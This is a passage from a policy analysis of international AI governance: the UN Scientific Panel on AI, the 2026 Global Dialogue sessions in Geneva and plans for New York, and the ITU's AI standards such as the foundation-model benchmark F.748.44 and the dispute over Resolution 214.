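| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writers, after outside review |
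| How long a cycle takes | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |
| Scope | Climate change | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |

Governments help define the IPCC's questions, comment on its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. This process is slow, and hostile governments can weaken or delay the text. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it embarrassing to dispute it at the next negotiation. The AI Panel gave up that advantage in exchange for speed and independence. The United States did not have to approve any of the Panel's July report, so it can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

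The Scientific Panel's speed is less impressive when compared with the Safety Report's. The Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit. The first full report followed in Paris in February 2025, and a second edition in early 2026. The Panel needed about four months for a preliminary report, so both methods can keep a similar pace. The British government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first full Safety Report.

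The two assessments also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for its "evidence dilemma" and for the problem of companies controlling safety data. Their agreement on such points is therefore not independent confirmation. The UN Panel mainly adds breadth by covering farming, schools, children's rights and neglected languages, which matter a great deal to countries that will never train a frontier model.

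### Politics and speed

A scientific body appointed by states raises the suspicion that governments will distort its findings. The Panel's first year gives little reason to worry that such a body will also be too slow, and a larger problem may be that its briefs come out too quickly. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The Panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version", on a subject where an error could have damaged its reputation.

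Oweke mainly argues that such a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, while isolating it completely from governments can make its findings irrelevant. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the Panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed working rules either, so they adopted a vague resolution. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure.

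The vague resolution gives the Panel's members freedom but leaves them open to challenge over how they reach conclusions. At the February vote, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This would answer many accusations of bias with few resources, and the Panel could do it without asking the Assembly for anything.

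Negotiators also widely agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. They wanted to protect the Panel from rivalry among UN organisations, and were unwilling to give its secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, together with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review its findings.

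Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are a serious weakness in a body whose authority depends on its reputation, even though they do not prove that anyone changed a finding. The weakness is worse because the resolution has no rule for handling a conflict once a member has disclosed it.

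Bias can also enter through definitions. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Panel defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who develop and train them. He considers this a political choice that could weaken accountability in later policies. His criticism of the definition is fair, but it is too harsh on the report as a whole, which repeatedly attributes harm to design decisions and notes that private firms make many of them. The omission still matters because lawmakers are more likely to copy the definition than to read the surrounding text.

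Supporters of the Panel reply that governments outside the leading AI countries trust no other source as much. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The United Nations wants the Panel to give states equal access to information. A ministry in a small country has good reason to be wary of a developer's safety claims or of an assessment by a government that wants to sell it technology. It can also expect a panel with many members from developing regions to ask about its farmers and languages.

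Governments voted 117 to 2 to create the Panel, and the representative of the developing countries' bloc regretted that anyone had called a vote. But governments can support the Panel's creation without trusting its findings, and these governments have had little time to show which sources they rely on when they write laws or buy AI systems. The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. A better test than the vote would be whether they use the Panel's work to challenge a company or a powerful government.

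### Information that companies keep to themselves

Resolution 79/325 does not give the Panel the power to demand information from AI companies. Panel members can consult outside experts informally, so they can ask a developer for unpublished test results, but the developer can refuse. Members who work for technology companies may know more than the public does, but they serve as individuals, and their employers can probably hold them to confidentiality.

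The July report shows how much this limits the Panel. Its account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, draws on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used the model to improve its Firefox browser. Mozilla reported fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These figures are better evidence than a developer's praise for its own model, because Mozilla could count its own repairs. But Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and the Panel had no right to test it or to see either organisation's unpublished results.

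The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is likely to learn of a danger only after a company, a victim or an outside researcher has disclosed it. A developer could use a model internally for months before announcing it, and the Panel might never know. Published evidence may also be biased if companies are more willing to release reassuring results than alarming ones. More scientists or a larger budget would not solve these problems. The Panel itself notes that outsiders need deeper access to a closed model to assess some methods of looking inside it.

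Governments could give the Panel some of the information it lacks. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and regulators could share summaries of those reports where confidentiality rules allow. The Panel could also seek voluntary access agreements with developers, as national AI safety institutes have done. But a company that can withdraw access at any time has some leverage over what the Panel publishes. A guaranteed right of access would have to come from national law or a treaty.

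## The Global Dialogue as a place to agree on rules

The Scientific Panel can tell governments what AI does, but governments still have to agree on what to do about it. The Global Dialogue is the UN's forum for that discussion. How useful it is for agreeing on rules depends on what the General Assembly allowed it to produce and on what governments did at its first two-day meeting, in Geneva in July 2026.

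### What the Dialogue may discuss and produce

The UN General Assembly set out the Dialogue's terms in resolution 79/325, which also created the Panel. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, next to another UN event. Governments take part along with "all relevant stakeholders", which in practice means companies, universities, engineers and campaign groups. The resolution names seven topics:

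- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including skills and computing power in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- whether different countries' approaches to governance can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

These topics are broad enough to cover almost any question about civilian AI. Military AI is excluded, as it is for the Panel, but this limits what the Dialogue can produce more than what speakers say there. Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons in his address, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening.

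Each session has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints. They pick the main topics and afterwards write a summary. The resolution asked for nothing more from the first session. A summary of this kind has much less force than the other texts that diplomats produce:

| Text | Who writes it | Whose agreement it needs | Effect on a state |
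|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs' summary | Two ambassadors | Only theirs | None, and any government can say the co-chairs misread the room |
| Negotiated declaration | Governments, usually line by line | All participating governments, or a majority if there is a vote | A political promise, which is embarrassing but not unlawful to break |
| Treaty | Governments, usually at a special conference | Each state that joins, normally by ratifying it | Legal duties for the states that join |

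The second session has a harder task because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. An agreed text would be close to a declaration, but the resolution does not specify what form the understandings should take or what happens if governments fail to agree.

### Two days in Geneva

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200. By either count, it was a far wider gathering than the earlier AI summits.

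The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others, and received over 1,500 written submissions. They grouped the seven topics into four clusters. Ministers shared the chairing of the discussions with people from outside government, who reported back on the second afternoon. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript, records their main points:

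- On AI's opportunities and wider effects, the chairs warned that most of the world could remain spectators while others captured the value. They wanted countries to adapt AI to local needs instead of racing to be first.
- On the AI divide, Senegal's minister said that West African countries still had to deal with connectivity, electricity and devices before they could benefit much from AI.
- On safe and trustworthy AI, participants asked for common definitions, shared evaluation methods and a way to report incidents across borders. They also proposed cross-border "sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under the eyes of regulators.
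- On human rights, participants agreed that children need protection. They also noted that nobody had heard from the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

The third cluster came closest to rule-making, because a regulator could adopt a shared definition or reporting form. But each chair had only two minutes to report on hours of discussion.

Tammsaar told the opening session that the objective was "not to eliminate differences" but to understand them and find areas of convergence. He hoped the Dialogue might lead to a "San Francisco moment" for AI, referring to the 1945 conference where governments completed the UN Charter. Delegates in San Francisco spent two months negotiating over a draft that the great powers had already prepared, while delegates in Geneva had no draft to work from.

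### What governments disagreed about

The first disagreement was about priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the written consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister summed up the case for capacity-building as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister explained that his country lacks computing power, expertise and reliable electricity, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards as everyone else.

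Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replied in effect that this is a false choice. He argued that the danger comes mainly from companies racing to build more capable models, whereas most of the benefits come from spreading the abilities that models already have. Governments could then restrain the race without holding back the spread of existing abilities. His distinction is useful, but it does not address how a country such as Malawi would fund a regulator. If poorer countries want help before they accept rules, someone has to provide the money, and the proposed Global Fund for AI has none to offer yet.

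Governments also differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded their approach in human rights law. The comparison suggests that negotiators would have to fight for any strong wording on human rights. It does not prove that Japan, for example, opposes such wording, because a government may leave a phrase out of a short statement for many reasons.

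"Interoperability" had wide support. It means that countries keep their own rules but make them compatible, so that a safety test in one country might count in another. Governments understood the term somewhat differently. The Dutch minister wanted national frameworks to rest on common standards for rights, safety and transparency, while Indonesia stressed respect for national circumstances and levels of development. Both could endorse interoperability and still disagree about whether a particular national law satisfied it.

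The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. An extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
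3. Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
4. Governing AI is too much for any one government, company or institution, so they need to cooperate, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" where they can do so.

These four points would probably not require any government to change a law. The third is especially mild, since a ministry can consider human rights and then decide against them. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). "Institutional forms" covers the choice between networks of existing bodies and a new agency, so the first Dialogue did not settle that choice.

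### Two calls for binding rules

On the second day, at least two governments raised the idea of a binding instrument. Austria's state secretary said the world needed a binding framework for the use of AI and that voluntary guidelines were not enough. The state secretary cited a charter on digital sovereignty, endorsed by 27 European countries, as evidence that fast agreement was possible. But those countries already share a parliament and a court, which makes them a poor model for the UN's 193 members.

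Bahrain was more tentative. Its minister said the kingdom was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, towards a study for a "global AI treaty initiative". That is several steps away from a draft treaty, and he described its aim as encouraging dialogue and cooperation while respecting national priorities.

The Global Dialogue had no procedure for a delegation to put a proposal to the room and have others accept, amend or reject it. The resolution had given it nothing to decide, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum". Delegates read prepared statements under a time limit, the sound system cut off those who ran over, and some governments never got to speak. The co-chairs could do little more than thank each speaker and call the next one.

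Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke immediately after Bahrain. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. She was not replying to Bahrain, but supporters of a treaty would have to overcome that position.

Neither Austria nor Bahrain asked for an international AI agency in these speeches. EJIL: Talk! found that participants often called for coordination but said little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. The main institutional idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to connect the many existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator.

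### The case against more talk

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the co-chairs with consulting widely and note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They mainly object that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They argue that another venue for describing AI's harms adds little, because researchers and campaign groups have documented many of them for years. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more debate from harms that are well established, and to base mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines on the established harms.

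Aneja and Gupta are right about the Dialogue's legal weakness, but it is up to the member states to fix it. The co-chairs cannot impose a disclosure rule that the General Assembly itself could only recommend. Aneja and Gupta also overstate the "absence of the United States". The United States attended and spoke, though at a working level, while many other countries sent ministers.

Civil society had better access to the written consultation than to the meeting itself. Civil society groups sent more written submissions than any other type of participant, but one of the human rights chairs, Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, named two invited participants who could not come because of visa refusals. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes five coalitions as asking for help with visas, places for civil society among the plenary speakers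 from developing countries, and at least two weeks' notice for speakers. The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines against practices such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, but the four areas of convergence contain no such prohibition.

This problem could get worse in the second cycle. The common understandings are for governments to agree on, and the co-chairs need only take other contributions "into account". People outside government will have less control as the Dialogue gets closer to producing a text that matters.

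Defenders of the Dialogue mostly make modest claims for it. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but expects it to help other countries form coalitions, for example to share computing power or agree on how to detect deepfakes. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the UN's strength is its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy, but that this inclusiveness also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept.

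### Does dialogue lead to treaties?

A more ambitious defence is that treaties often begin as talks that have no power to produce them. The UN's agreement on marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control, began with a working group that the General Assembly set up in 2004 to study the subject. The group met nine times between 2006 and 2015, and for several years its members disagreed about whether the world needed a new treaty.

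In 2011 the group agreed that governments would handle four subjects together: marine genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments and help for developing countries. This allowed rich and poor countries to trade concessions. In 2015 the Assembly decided to develop a binding treaty, and a negotiating conference opened in 2018. Its rules allowed a two-thirds vote if governments could not reach consensus, so no single government could block the text. Governments adopted the treaty in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026.

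Talks on autonomous weapons have gone differently. Government experts began meeting informally in Geneva in 2014 under an existing UN-backed convention on conventional weapons, and a formal group followed in 2017. In 2019, governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. But the group works by consensus, and several military powers did not want a new ban. Twelve years after the first meeting, Guterres told the Geneva audience that states were "already at the discussion table".

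Repeated dialogue doesn't explain why one process succeeded and the other failed, because both had plenty of it. In the high seas case, governments agreed on a limited package, gave negotiators a mandate to write a treaty and removed the single-state veto. The weapons experts had principles, but a single state could still block agreement. The stakes also differed. Few governments thought their survival depended on marine genetic resources, while armed forces think autonomous weapons could give them a decisive advantage.

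AI governance includes both kinds of problem. Common terms and incident reporting forms resemble the high seas package, since most countries gain from them and none gives up much. Limits on frontier models look more like the weapons talks, because the two countries that would have to accept most of the restrictions regard AI as central to their power. The Dialogue could plausibly lead to an agreement on terms and forms but not on limits for frontier models.

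Speed is another difficulty. Seventeen years passed between the high seas group's first meeting and the treaty's adoption. At that pace, talks on an AI treaty that began in Geneva in 2026 would produce one in 2043. Tallinn told the closing panel that AI now changes from quarter to quarter, and that governance on a yearly cycle would be a problem.

### The second cycle

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN as the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The common understandings will then feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September.

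The new co-chairs have less than seven months between their appointment and the session to find a text that governments can accept. The Dialogue's future is also up for negotiation. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at an expert meeting in July believed it had a mandate for only one more session. The resolution is less clear-cut. It calls for yearly meetings, sets the locations of the first two, and says the Assembly may decide during the review whether to continue the Dialogue. A government that dislikes the Dialogue will have an easy opportunity to weaken it or let it lapse.

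Expectations for the Global Dialogue differ widely. Namibia's minister said success in May would mean a shared but flexible framework that small states could use as a template for their own laws. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, did not expect a full agreement on governance and spoke only of establishing its parameters. Costa Rica has suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House breaks this down into shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and evaluation methods in many languages.

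Costa Rica's proposal offers a good test because its parts are specific enough to check. Governments would have made real progress if, by the end of September 2027, they had

- agreed on a text themselves, instead of leaving it to the co-chairs to describe their views
- chosen at least one practical measure, such as a common form for incident reports, and named a body and a date for delivering it
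- secured the acceptance, or at least the silence, of both the United States and China
- renewed the Dialogue with authority to negotiate on a defined list of subjects.

The last of these would matter most, because that step turned the high seas discussions into a treaty negotiation. A second co-chairs' summary instead of an agreed text would be a clear sign that the Dialogue had stalled, as would common understandings that only repeat the resolution's seven topics, followed by a renewal on the same terms.

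The most likely outcome is probably somewhere in between. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI and the ability to govern it as the one recurring theme in Geneva that could produce commitments, and governments put capacity first. An agreement on training, shared computing and local-language data would help many countries, but it would leave the rules for frontier models to national governments, the companies and any agreement between the United States and China.

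## The ITU's mandate on AI, its standards and the dispute in Doha

If governments at the Global Dialogue agree on common terms or shared ways of testing AI, engineers will still have to turn the agreement into measurements and procedures. The ITU does this work for telecommunications. It also has more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in preparation, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The secretariat wrote the report for the Council, the member states that oversee the ITU between conferences. Members disagree about how much AI work a telecommunications organisation should do. They agreed on a narrow role for the ITU in Resolution 214 in 2022, and argued about the question again in Doha in November 2026.

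### What Resolution 214 allows

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214 in Bucharest in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the full text, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the ITU should continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and foster the networks and other infrastructure that people need to use AI. Both tasks must stay "within its mandate and core competencies".

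The resolution does not address the safety of frontier models. The words "safety", "risk", "ethics" and "regulation" do not appear in it, and the closest it comes is acknowledging that AI in telecommunications "brings both opportunities and challenges". It also does not tell the ITU to write AI standards, and mentions them only as the work of other organisations, including UNESCO and a joint committee of two other standards bodies. But it asks the heads of the ITU's three bureaux to keep supporting AI work in their Sectors. One of those Sectors writes standards, so work on AI standards has continued despite the omission.

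The resolution does not define "ICTs", which weakens the limit. Read narrowly, the term covers AI that helps to run networks, but a broad reading would include almost any AI system, because a chatbot that people reach through the internet is itself an information technology.

| Possible ITU work | Does Resolution 214 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A standard for AI that manages traffic in a mobile network | Yes, this is the main case its authors had in mind |
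| Advice on AI for regulators in developing countries | Yes, where it concerns AI in support of telecommunications |
| A way to check the identity of AI agents that communicate over networks | Probably |
| A general benchmark for language models | Only on a broad reading of "ICTs" |
| A limit on dangerous abilities, or inspections of frontier laboratories | No |

In practice the ITU interprets the term broadly. Its study groups, where members draft standards, have worked on robots, image compression and the environmental impact of AI as well as on networks. The secretariat also cites other sources of authority, including resolutions from the ITU's standards assembly in New Delhi in 2024 and its development conference in Baku in 2025. The vagueness suits everyone as long as the work is uncontroversial, but it would become a problem if the ITU took up a subject that a powerful member wanted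 to keep out, because that member could argue that the ITU had never had permission to work on it.

### AI for Good and its Global Commission

AI for Good, the ITU's best-known AI activity, involves few standards. It started in 2017 to find practical uses of AI for global problems, and the ITU now runs it with more than 50 UN partners. It includes an annual summit in Geneva, competitions for start-ups, almost daily online seminars and a networking platform with over 55,000 members. The 2026 summit and a parallel UN forum on the information society drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

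Some of the ITU's projects are clearly useful. One uses AI to map where people live beyond the reach of mobile disaster warnings, with results for 33 countries so far. Another provides farming advice to smallholders in Lesotho. These projects help share AI's benefits but do not set rules for the companies that build AI models.

In July 2026 the ITU added an AI for Good Global Commission. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that it was unveiled by the Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, leaders of UN bodies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, but the American and Chinese governments are absent.

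The commission's job is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it cannot make rules. It is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. About a quarter of the world's population was still offline in 2026. This is not all the Broadband Commission's fault, since it could not build networks or make others build them, but it shows that a group of prominent advocates can guarantee little.

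Civil society groups and academics have no seats on the commission. Signatories of an open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that state and corporate perspectives alone cannot shape AI governance. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people hear about abuses soonest. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that attendees had spent the week of the summit listening to industry's idea of what "good" means.

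The complaint is fair because the commission wants to build trust, and people harmed by AI are unlikely to trust a group made up of the companies that sell it and those companies' governments. It would matter even more if the commission started drafting standards or advising on regulation. The summit's finances are also open to suspicion. The ITU lists Google, Lenovo, TikTok and Microsoft among the partners for the 2026 event, and introduced a participation fee that year. Corporate sponsorship, though normal for a large conference, is harder to defend when the conference is about the sponsors' products.

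The ITU has few staff and little money of its own for AI work. An internal review in 2025 counted over 100 AI activities and more than 40 employees who act as "active AI curators", though they may not work on AI full time. That may be enough to support standards meetings, because companies and ministries send the engineers who draft the standards, but it would not be enough to test frontier models.

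The secretariat reported to the ITU Council in March 2026 that it had asked for more funding for AI, but the report didn't give the amount. It may struggle to get this money from members' regular contributions. The Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), a list of positions for the Doha conference, calls for no nominal growth in the unit on which the ITU bases those contributions, which would be a cut after inflation. Outside donors already pay for some of the work. Japan, for instance, funded a training project on AI and standards that reached 253 people from 16 countries in 2025.

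### How a Chinese proposal became an ITU benchmark

Recommendation F.748.44 concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that other people can adapt them to many tasks. It sets out how to benchmark such a model, that is, how to measure it with a fixed set of tests. According to Stokel-Walker, its promoters call it the world's first international standard for this purpose. It took less than a year to write and approve:

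1. On 1 April 2024, the state-owned operator China Telecom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) submitted the idea to Study Group 16, which dealt with multimedia. The submission was China Telecom and MIIT's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024).
2. The study group met in Rennes, France, from 15 to 26 April, and an editor produced the first draft there.
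3. In June the ITU registered the project in its work programme and listed four editors.
4. Study Group 21, which had taken over the project, gave its consent on 24 January 2025.
5. The ITU approved the standard on 16 March 2025.

The last two steps followed the ITU's fast procedure for technical standards. Once a study group consents to a draft, members have a few weeks to comment, and the ITU approves the text unless one of them raises a substantial objection. Because governments do not have to vote, the ITU can finish a standard in months, but it also treats members that do not respond as agreeing. A small country that cannot send an engineer to the study group may not learn of the standard until a supplier mentions it.

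The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) covers six qualities of a model: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. It also covers test data, methods and tools, and describes both automated and human evaluation. According to *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the ITU's overview of this family of standards, the test data should include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. A company choosing between two models for customer service could give both the same kinds of test and compare the results.

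The project started with somewhat larger aims. The ITU's entry for the draft, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), argued that society needs evaluation to understand the potential risks of such models. But none of the six qualities covers whether a model helps people make weapons, deceives them or resists human control. Reliability and robustness matter for the safety of ordinary products, and a hospital would want to check them. A model could still do well on all six and be very dangerous, because better reasoning and wider knowledge also make it more useful to an attacker.

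Later projects come closer to addressing safety. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* explains that Recommendation F.748.77, which the ITU approved in December 2025, provides a general framework for assessing the performance, reliability and security of foundation models. That same month, the ITU's cybersecurity group told other standards bodies in *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) that it had begun guidelines for a security benchmark. Security in this sense usually means protection against attackers, so a secure model can still do something that its developer never wanted.

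So far the main user of F.748.44 seems to be the organisation promoting it. Stokel-Walker reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, leads an effort to turn the standard into a testing system that its backers describe as global public infrastructure. They launched an international initiative for this at the July summit. A workshop there covered evaluation methods, global benchmarks and ways to cooperate. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), a post by one of the participating organisations, describes the workshop as an open, exploratory discussion. Leading American developers generally report results on benchmarks from companies, universities and non-profit groups instead. Unless they or their customers start using the ITU's method, regulators will learn little from it about the most capable models.

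### From voluntary standard to legal duty

An ITU Recommendation is not legally binding when the ITU approves it. It becomes binding only if a body with power over a market, such as a legislature, public buyer or trade tribunal, requires compliance.

A legislator can write the standard into a law, so that nobody may sell a product that does not meet it. The European Union prefers to leave companies a choice. Under its AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for a high-risk system gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. A company may use another method if it shows that the method is good enough, but most will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard. European standards bodies write the standards that give this presumption, so an ITU Recommendation would have the same effect only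 if they adopted its content.

A government can require a voluntary standard in public procurement without passing a new law. A health ministry that wants to buy a chatbot but has nobody who can test it could ask every bidder for results under F.748.44 and reject those who refuse. The standard would remain formally voluntary, but a company that wanted the contract would have to follow it. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), another standards body, said that standards give companies credibility and "access to markets", and make them easier to finance.

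Trade law puts less direct pressure on countries to follow ITU standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule to challenge the European Union, which allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". A voluntary international food standard was less strict about the species that Peru sold, and Peru won the case in 2002. A country that invented its own test for AI products instead of using a suitable ITU standard could face a similar complaint. The agreement covers only goods, so it could apply to a robot with AI inside, but probably not to a chatbot that customers use over the internet.

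In China, the same authorities can work on both ITU and domestic standards. MIIT, which helped to propose F.748.44, also approves standards for Chinese industry. In August 2026 it announced that it had approved a series of standards for large-model platforms, led by CAICT, with four due to take effect in November, according to Yicai's Chinese financial news report *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026). China also has a national standard on testing large models, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025). It took effect about two weeks before the ITU approved F.748.44, and both include tests of understanding and generation. The similarity could come from cooperation between the drafters or from common practice in the field. The Chinese standard is a recommended standard, so it also needs a law or a contract to make it compulsory.

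Chinese regulators apparently want more than these tests can offer. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the regulators have started building a separate national safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and false answers.

Companies and governments can also commit voluntarily to a standard. In November 2026, the ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched a pledge on AI's environmental footprint. According to the ITU, signatories promise measurable actions in line with internationally recognised standards.

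All these methods work best on products for sale. A frontier developer may use its strongest model only internally, where no customer can demand a test report and no product rule applies. A law could still cover that model, but it would have to regulate development directly, and the ITU's current standards were not written for that purpose.

### Other standards bodies and the Chinese presence

The ITU has strong competitors in AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, which bring together national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic was certified in January 2025. Frontier companies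 have thus begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but not yet F.748.44. However, certification only shows that a company has a sensible process for managing AI, so a certified company can still build a dangerous model.

Overlap between the organisations wastes experts' time and lets a company pick the easiest test. The ITU's work programme lists no cooperation with another body on F.748.44. For F.748.77, it lists SC 42 and a committee of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. Coordination therefore appears to have improved. The four organisations have also contributed more than 800 standards and technical publications to a shared exchange database.

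The database is useful for a ministry that wants to know what already exists. The UN's Advisory Body had also wanted standards to be compared, and some of that work happens elsewhere. The ITU, ISO and the IEC hold a yearly summit on AI standards, which adopted a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. A related group has published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. But none of these arrangements can decide which of two competing standards a government should use.

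Chinese organisations are especially active in the ITU's groups. F.748.44 was one of several proposals they made in April 2024. Another, *Proposed a new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), covers models that process images. It came from China Mobile, China Telecom, MIIT, State Grid and Zhejiang Lab, with no foreign co-sponsor. In July 2026 the ITU started a group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) under Chinese leadership, with its next meeting planned for Hangzhou. China Telecom also provided the lead contact for APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, an Asia-Pacific proposal on safe and trustworthy AI in telecommunications. Experts from India, Malaysia and Iran helped to coordinate it.

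Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity group, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves."

This presence gives China influence, because whoever writes the first draft chooses what a test measures, and other members mostly suggest changes. A benchmark for "knowledge" could, for instance, treat one government's account of a disputed event as the right answer. Nothing in the published outline of F.748.44 points to such a bias, and its six qualities would be familiar to American evaluators. Chinese members also don't control the ITU. The coalition behind a new group on verifying the identity of AI agents includes the French and Korean governments and the French company Thales, alongside Huawei and China Mobile.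 Western companies that dislike the direction of the work can join a study group and object. If they stay away, governments that rely on the ITU for standards will get standards written by the members who took part.

### The fight over Resolution 214

The United States helped create the resolution that it later tried to rewrite. In September 2022, Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) proposed a draft, and European governments submitted their own. The adopted text combined the two drafts.

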